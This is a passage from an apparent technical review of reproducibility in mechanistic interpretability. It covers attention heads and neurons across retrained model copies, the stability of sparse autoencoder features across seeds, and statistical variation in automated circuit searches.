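Trott used the nine copies at four of these sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to study a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The score for head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

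$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that the head pays to token $j$ when it processes token $i$. A head's attention from each token sums to 1, so $R_h$ is the average share that goes to the previous token. Trott computed it on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and recorded the highest score in each copy.

At every size, the highest score rose sharply around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 copies explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for copies of the same size and 0.95 for copies of different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. In regressions on the logarithm of the number of parameters, the coefficients were −0.18 for the onset, 0.01 for the slope and 0.07 for the peak, all statistically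 significant.

The heads' positions were less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, and positions varied more between model sizes. There was some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

The 0.99 correlation in timing is less impressive than it looks, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 steps. The positional results depend partly on the score used. They changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself, though the developmental results held. Trott also didn't test whether these heads affect the model's predictions, so the study shows that they share a pattern of attention but not that they share a function.

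### Matching heads one by one

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all heads without first deciding what any of them does. They trained 26 model designs, with 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each 12-layer one. For each head, they recorded the attention pattern on 100 prompts, compared it with the patterns of every head in the same layer of another copy, and kept the highest similarity score. A head's stability is the average of these scores over all the other copies, and a stability of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same pattern.

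In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then recovered towards the last layer. Deeper models had a larger dip. Some of the variation comes from the training method. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that also keeps weights small, made heads noticeably more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well they predicted text.

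Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers are also the least similar to other heads in the same layer. A head in a layer full of similar heads has more chances of a good match, so redundancy may explain some of the stability of early layers. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The figure of 0.70 is therefore specific to a set of prompts as well as to a design.

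For the Mary-and-John task, He and colleagues list which heads carried the answer in their transplant test on GPT-2 small and the five retrained copies, and how often the transplant succeeded.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |
| Retrained, seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Retrained, seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Retrained, seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
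| Retrained, seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Retrained, seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |

No two models have the same set of heads. But every retrained copy has one of its heads in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, which suggests that position matters. The three heads in OpenAI's model are all S-inhibition heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The transplants show that the heads in the retrained copies carry the answer but not how they do it, so the pairs may or may not work the same way. OpenAI also used different training data, so the seed alone can't explain why its model needs a third head.

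Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuit for this task through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using one run per size. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size. Individual heads later gained or lost roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

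Even when heads play the same role in different models, they can affect performance differently. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads work against the right answer by making words that have already appeared in the text less likely. Tigges and colleagues found that such heads also exist in the Pythia models, but there they help by making the wrong name less likely. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 small would wrongly expect them to hurt Pythia's performance on this task.

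### Few individual neurons recur

A neuron is a much smaller unit than a head, and few of them have counterparts in other copies. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each neuron $i$ in copy $a$, they searched every other copy for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it. Among tens of thousands of candidates some will correlate by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

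$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Bigl(\max_{j}\,\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_{j}\,\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m}\Bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

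Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled reason to choose a threshold of 0.5, and the choice greatly changes the share of neurons counted as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five copies of GPT-2 small at three stages of training. Three quarters of the way through, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan, Chou and colleagues matched neurons with one other copy at a time on 5 million tokens, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four other copies on 100 million. Within the newer study, which used one procedure throughout, the share at 0.5 grew from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters.

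Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changes the model's predictions far more than switching off the rest. That would be remarkable, since the rest outnumber the universal neurons by about sixteen to one, and another team should check it.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word and others to the position in the text, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a particular letter for 18 of the 26 letters. They also found that, from about the middle of GPT-2 medium onwards, more and more neurons raise the probability of a set of related words, such as years. In the final layers, neurons that lower such probabilities become more common instead. All five copies showed this pattern, although only about one neuron in eighty had a clear counterpart in the other copies.

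### The same information in rotated coordinates

Directions in the residual stream pose a different problem because the stream has no natural axes. Neurons do provide such axes, since each one applies its non-linear function to a single number. If someone rotated all the residual stream's coordinates and adjusted the weights to compensate, the network would behave almost exactly as before, so little in training would lead two copies to use the same coordinates.

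McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed on another, rebuilding its activations less accurately than a constant guess of the average would. McCann then ran the same text through both copies and found the rotation $R$ that best aligned their activations $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert X_2 R - X_1 \rVert$$

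After this one matrix multiplication, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second copy as on the first. Researchers could then reuse one copy's feature labels on another.

The result comes from McCann, an independent researcher working with small models. McCann reports that 98% of the feature directions in two copies' dictionaries matched before any rotation. This is puzzling because a random rotation should destroy nearly all such matches. They may come from something the autoencoders had in common, such as their starting weights.

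Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable across copies than the attention heads, which appears to conflict with this. But they compared heads by matching attention patterns entry by entry, and residual streams with a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Residual streams can therefore score high even if every coordinate differs between copies. The two scores are also on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show how much more stable the residual stream is.

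### Claims about one head and claims about a kind of head

The jobs attention heads do, their approximate depth and when they appear in training are fairly consistent across retrained copies of a model, but head numbers, most individual neurons and raw directions are not. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey. They find support for weak universality, in which attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, but less for strong universality, where the evidence comes mostly from similarity scores that have proved fragile.

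A claim about a family of models, such as "Pythia models develop a previous-token head after about 2 billion tokens," can be tested on each new copy if it specifies the family and the score that counts as success. "Head 5.1 attends to the previous token" describes only one trained model, so it can't be used to predict what the next one will do.

The general claim is easy to satisfy by accident, because a network with 144 heads will probably contain one that scores fairly well on almost any test, and Trott's measure picks the best head in each copy. A baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons would help. The general claim also doesn't tell an engineer which head to edit or monitor. Someone responsible for a single deployed model may reasonably care only about that model, and automated tools could search each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still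 need a vocabulary for describing how the models they had searched are similar and different.

The evidence for general claims comes from models much smaller than the ones people use. Van der Wal and colleagues limited their study to models with at most 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention that another team trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model but has not released them.

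## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same data

Retrained copies of a language model differ, and so can two sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of a single copy. Several teams have run this experiment since 2025, with results ranging from pairs that learned mostly the same features to pairs that shared very few.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

At one chosen place in a frozen language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, each token produces a vector of activations $x$. The SAE's encoder turns $x$ into the feature strengths $f(x)$, from which its decoder builds the approximation $\hat{x}$:

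$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$, while $\sigma$ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions that make up the dictionary. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the corresponding feature switches on. The training loss is

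$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many features at once. An SAE has more features than the activations have dimensions, so without pressure towards sparsity it could reconstruct any activation in infinitely many ways, none of them informative.

A standard SAE applies a ReLU and penalizes the sum of the feature strengths. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty, because it keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ is the average number of features kept per token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, and a Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

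The order of features is arbitrary and differs between seeds, so researchers match features across runs before comparing them. Some of the remaining differences arise because the loss has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves), and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. Others would persist even if training always found a best solution, because several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

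### Features that appear in only one run

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) first compares two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose compared the dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the features once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The similarities fell into a high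 group and a low group, and this cut-off separates the two. By this rule, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a model fifty times larger, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation, but a handful of extra runs clearly doesn't find all the features.

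Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the pair's similarity was 0.10. A researcher who had labelled only the second dictionary might never have found the first feature.

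Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or allowed more features to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, standard and Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common, but they used standard SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose also identified a shared seed as a likely source of agreement between SAEs. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs published by Google DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so the match probably depends on that choice. A shared seed could also explain McCann's puzzling match between dictionaries from two unrotated copies of Pythia-70M.

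### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs can be much more consistent than this. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $d$ features each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{|\langle a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

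Here $a_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of the features. The measure is the average absolute cosine under the best pairing, so opposite directions count as the same. Two unrelated dictionaries of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would score roughly 0.15.

Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem from dictionary learning, an older field that studies the same decomposition problem. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two different combinations of at most $k$ features add up to the same vector. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct a sufficiently rich set of examples perfectly, using $k$ features for each example, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale.

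They also prove that an SAE meets the condition if its encoder always recovers exactly the features that its decoder combined. If two combinations gave the same vector, the encoder would have to return two different outputs for one input, which is impossible. TopK training encourages an SAE to meet these requirements, because it enforces the limit of $k$ directly and optimizes only for reconstruction.

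Real training is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error. The theorem also uses a set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, or about $10^{133}$ for a dictionary of 16,384 features with 20 active, while Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples than the theorem uses may well be enough, but it doesn't guarantee this. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, and only experiments can show how consistent SAEs are in practice.

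Their synthetic experiments start from a known dictionary, so they can compare it with what an SAE learned. They generated 50,000 points in eight dimensions, each a combination of three out of 16 true features. TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true dictionary, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. The TopK SAEs had an advantage because they were given the correct value of $k$. The standard SAEs had also recovered almost nothing, since a rough calculation puts the score of two unrelated dictionaries of this size at about 0.6.

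When the dictionary was the wrong size, the two kinds of agreement came apart:

| True features | Learned features | Similarity to the truth | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with a larger dictionary than it needs learns several good versions of each true feature, and different runs learn different versions. An SAE whose dictionary is too small can't represent every feature, so both scores fall, though less for common features. When Song and colleagues made some groups of true features appear more often than others, the SAEs used a disproportionate share of their dictionary for the frequent groups and recovered them better.

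For their tests on real language models, they trained seven types of SAE, with three seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Gemma 2 2B. Five of the types scored as follows:

| Type | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK ranked first on both models, but JumpReLU went from nearly last on one to a tie for second on the other, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

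Similarity varied widely around the average. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the 127 rarest features, which were active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens in a million, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners. The 33 most frequent features averaged 0.96, and most features lay in between, at around 0.84.

Song and colleagues also checked whether features with similar directions have similar meanings. They had GPT-4.1 describe each feature from the ten passages that activated it most, then rate the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.11 averaged 1.7, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Each average covers only 20 pairs, and the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, but the ratings rise steeply with cosine similarity. A researcher could probably reuse the label of a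 closely matched feature, and about 83% of all pairs were in the top band.

### Why the two studies disagree about TopK

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs more dependent on the seed than standard ones, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the reason is that an average similarity and a count of features above a cut-off are different quantities. Take two pairs of tiny dictionaries with three features each:

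| | Matched similarities | Average | Features at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.95, 0.90, 0.25 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 |
| Second pair | 0.69, 0.69, 0.72 | 0.70 | 1 of 3 |

The two pairs have the same PW-MCC, but the first looks twice as consistent under the cut-off. Paulo and Belrose's rule is even stricter because it also requires the encoder directions to match.

Dead features, which never activate, also lower an average. They receive little or no training signal, so their directions stay close to their random starting points and match nothing in the other dictionary. Song and colleagues found more dead features in standard SAEs than in TopK SAEs, which lowers the standard SAEs' average more, even though nobody would use those features.

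Paulo and Belrose also used dictionaries two to eight times the size of Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, and examined the output of neuron layers rather than the residual stream. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each SAE type and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. This is a fair way to show how consistent an SAE can be, but it overstates the consistency someone would get by tuning for reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, the selected settings for TopK and standard SAEs were the sparsest ones tried, so a wider search might have raised either score.

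Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with $k$ fixed at 40 and got an average similarity of 0.81, almost the same figure. Their dictionaries had only 4,096 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

The most direct test of the two types comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs, trained with different starting weights on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features and 64 active. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then ran the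 same analysis on other types of SAE:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

On this evidence, Paulo and Belrose were right that standard autoencoders are more stable than TopK ones, at least for GPT-2. But the standard type rebuilds activations less accurately with the same number of active features. Where the two types explain about the same share of the variance (the second and third rows), the standard type is still more stable, but it uses almost three times as many active features. Among TopK autoencoders, a smaller $k$ gives more stable features. Similarly, when Song and colleagues searched for the most consistent setting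 on Pythia-160M, the best was the smallest $k$ they tried.

So the claims that TopK SAEs are consistent and that they depend on the seed can both be true of the same dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries with 64 active features, half the features recur in almost every training run and a tenth in almost none. Comparing the consistency of different SAE types therefore requires specifying the measure, the sparsity and the reconstruction error.

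### Similar dictionaries that describe a token differently

When researchers use an SAE to explain what a model does with a sentence, they look at the active features, and these depend on the encoder as well as the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues compared both the dictionaries and the active features of two TopK SAEs. They paired the SAEs' features by direction, then computed the Jaccard index of the active features on each input, which is the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The average was 0.40, or roughly 23 of the 40 active features in common, even though the dictionaries had a similarity of 0.81.

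They also prove that this can happen with a perfectly stable dictionary. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs.

Nelson and colleagues tried three remedies. They allowed negative feature strengths, since ordinary SAEs often need two opposite features for one direction. They also penalized features that tend to be active together for pointing in similar directions, and replaced the single encoding step with five. On synthetic data, the full combination raised the overlap in active features from 0.11 to nearly 1. On Pythia-160M, negative strengths alone raised it from 0.40 to 0.63, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.53, and adding the five-step encoder as well lowered it to 0.38. The full combination reconstructed Pythia's activations more accurately than any other version,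 even though it didn't improve the overlap.

This is a serious limitation of PW-MCC and of every measure that compares only directions. Two SAEs with a score of 0.81 could lead two researchers to different accounts of the same sentence.

### What comes back when single features don't

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for the unstable features. Suppose part of the activations fills a plane, and an SAE may use two features for each point. One dictionary has the directions east and north, and it represents a certain point as three steps east and one step north. Another has the diagonals northeast and southeast, and it represents the same point as two diagonal steps northeast and one southeast. Both representations are exact and equally sparse, and both dictionaries span the same plane, yet they have no direction in common.

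To check that this mechanism can produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but each feature they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The uniqueness theorem does not cover this case, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which makes the dictionary ambiguous.

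Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The unstable features spread over fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones (59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80%). The main directions of the space that unstable features occupy in one dictionary also describe the unstable features of another dictionary well. The researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises in this way.

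Removing the unstable features does little damage. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to concern spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

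Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether stable features could be identified without extra training runs. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds per setting, and called a feature stable if both of the other dictionaries contained a match. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable with 64 active per input, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256.

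They then tried to predict stability from six statistics of a single run. The best predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, while how often a feature was active did so 61% of the time. All six statistics together reached 87%. These figures leave out features that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

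Lim and colleagues had expected features in crowded regions to be less stable, since crowding should give an SAE more freedom to choose its directions. They suggest that these regions may hold important concepts to which every run devotes capacity. Another possibility is that a crowded region will always contain some direction that passes the 0.7 cut-off by chance. They tested this by comparing when the paired features were active. Across tokens, the activity of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The pairs are therefore genuine, but it is still unclear why crowding predicts them.

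The predictor, trained on Pythia-70M, also worked on other models. It did almost as well on Pythia-160M as a predictor trained there (85% in both cases). On GPT-2 small it reached 77%, against 82% for one trained on GPT-2's own features, but only after the team rescaled the statistics for that model. Without rescaling it got 41%, worse than guessing.

### Training changes that raise agreement

The simplest remedy is more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, these are the shares of features that passed the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose:

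| Tokens | BatchTopK | Standard ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the BatchTopK features matched. Someone who watched only the reconstruction error would have stopped training there. Matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features even then, but that agreement doesn't imply that the paired features have the same meaning. In one pair from the standard SAEs, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

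These numbers may overstate the method's reproducibility. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights, as in Gemma Scope. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty left about 90% of the dictionary dead. The SAE with 40 active features per input had only 1,699 live features, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit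 comes from finding a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 features might do as well, but they didn't run that comparison.

They also tested steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and checks whether the text moves towards the feature's concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the second figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features, for which the team obtained no valid description. If all of those counted as failures, the rate would be 8.0%.

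Without the penalty, Jedryszek and Crook found that under 2% of features were stable. Lim and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-70M, and found 64% stable at their sparsest setting. Jedryszek and Crook's strict matching rule explains only a little of this gap, because fewer than 10% of their features matched even on decoder directions alone. They also used a dictionary twice as large and a different training recipe, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

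Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tried to make separate training runs learn the same feature directions in the same order. At each training step, their ordered SAE reconstructs the activations using only the features before a randomly chosen cut-off, which pushes the most useful features to the front. The earlier Matryoshka SAE uses only a handful of cut-offs, so the order of features between cut-offs is arbitrary.

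Wang, Quach and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those in the theorem Song and colleagues use, the best ordered SAE recovers the true features in order of frequency. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the order of the features matched more closely between two ordered SAEs than between two Matryoshka SAEs, and so did the early features themselves. Over the whole dictionary, though, the features of the ordered SAEs were less similar than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, so the method makes early features more consistent at the expense of later ones.

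Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. They used these to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly. The new SAE contained few unstable features and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training the other SAEs first.

### Stable features can still be wrong

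Agreement between runs is evidence of truth only if the runs don't make the same mistakes. Wang, Quach and colleagues' synthetic test, with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, shows that they can:

| Type | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed cut-offs | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

If two runs made independent errors, each should resemble the truth more than it resembles the other run. The ordered SAEs fit this pattern. The TopK SAEs resemble each other more than they resemble the truth, so they must share some errors. They are a counterexample to Song and colleagues' description of PW-MCC as a "practical lower bound" on similarity to the truth.

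Song and colleagues describe another way SAEs can make the same mistake in every training run. If $k$ is smaller than the number of features that are actually active, the SAE has to merge or ignore some of them, and it may do so in the same way each time. They advise treating a high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction as a warning sign. This also casts some doubt on choosing $k$ by PW-MCC alone, as they did for their main results.

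Disagreement between runs doesn't prove error either. In the synthetic case with twice as many learned features as true ones, the runs had a similarity of 0.95 to the truth but only 0.77 to each other, because each had picked different good versions of the same features. This result counts against the claim by Nelson and colleagues that if two SAEs uncover different candidate mechanisms, they "surely cannot both be correct".

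Checking whether features reappear across seeds exposes one failure that readable descriptions miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. Many features still received descriptions that predicted their activity well, but few of those features reappeared with another seed.

### A useful decomposition or a list of features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. If that is right, a second dictionary with different features is no cause for alarm, because both dictionaries can be useful descriptions of the same activations.

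An SAE can be useful even if its features differ from those of another SAE. Ghosh and colleagues' small BatchTopK dictionaries were nearly as good as the large one at reconstruction and several practical tests, although only a few per cent of their features matched strictly. For many purposes, one fixed dictionary is enough. For instance, the researchers who use Bloom's labels for GPT-2 small all downloaded the same file, so they are working with the same features.

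Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is worth more to science when its parts are shown to be stable, and that a circuit built from features that change between runs is hard to verify. Their results, and those of Gerasimov and colleagues, also show that the all-or-nothing version of the pragmatic view is too strong. A decomposition that arose by chance wouldn't reproduce half its features in nearly every one of 96 runs, or stop reproducing them when the underlying model is random. Something in the activations must favour those directions, even if they aren't the model's "true" features.

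The dispute matters most for claims about a whole dictionary. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that SAEs would let researchers list every feature in a model and so check, for instance, that it will never lie. Unmatched features are a serious problem for that goal. If an auditor searches one dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none, another seed might still have produced one, since about a third of each dictionary's features in the nine-seed experiment appeared in no other run. The risk is greatest for concepts that rarely occur in the training text, because the rarest features are the least reproducible. The auditor could train and label more dictionaries, but each new one would bring features that the others lack.

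## Circuits recomputed from resampled data

The results of automated circuit searches can change with the sample of sentences, even though the searches have no starting weights to vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is therefore an estimate, like an opinion poll result, and should come with a margin of error. They set out to measure that margin.

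### How a search produces a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the Mary-and-John circuit by hand. Automated searches treat the model as a set of components (attention heads and layers of neurons) joined by connections, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in this scheme. The searches that Méloux and colleagues study have three stages:

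1. For each input, the search scores every connection by how much the output changes when that connection carries the activity it would have on a corrupted input.
2. It averages each connection's scores over the dataset.
3. It keeps the connections whose averages are furthest from zero and discards the rest.

The score comes from activation patching on one connection at a time. For a single pair of inputs it is exact, because researchers can run the network with and without the patch and subtract the results. But this takes two runs per connection and input, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 sentences on GPT-2 small.

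Most searches therefore use an approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) measures how steeply the output changes with the activity on a connection, and multiplies this slope by how far the swap would move that activity. It can score every connection on an input with two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. The estimate would be exact if networks were linear, but they are not, so the slope at one point can be misleading. EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) instead averages the slope over several points between the intact and the corrupted input.

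### Small changes near the cut

Méloux and colleagues compared exact scores with EAP's estimates on GPT-2 small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the exact scores across inputs was about half their mean. The standard deviation of EAP's scores was often larger than their mean. The paper's description of the experiment mentions only the Mary-and-John task, but the caption of the main plot mentions a task about comparing years, and the list of limitations mentions both. An appendix has a similar plot for the Mary-and-John task, so the finding probably holds for both tasks.

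A score that varies a lot between inputs can still have a reliable average, because the average's error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the average is typically off by 5% if the scores' standard deviation is half their mean, and by 10% if it equals their mean.

The trouble starts at the third stage, where a small difference in averages decides whether a connection is included in the circuit. Suppose two connections are candidates for the last place in a circuit, with true averages of 1.00 and 0.97. If each has a standard deviation equal to its mean and their errors are independent, a sample of 100 inputs will put them in the wrong order about four times in ten. With 10,000 inputs, that would happen less than 2% of the time. A search with many near-ties around its cutoff can therefore return quite different circuits even when the averages barely change.

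### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for estimating how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. The bootstrap draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 such datasets, reran the EAP-IG search on each, and compared every pair of the resulting circuits.

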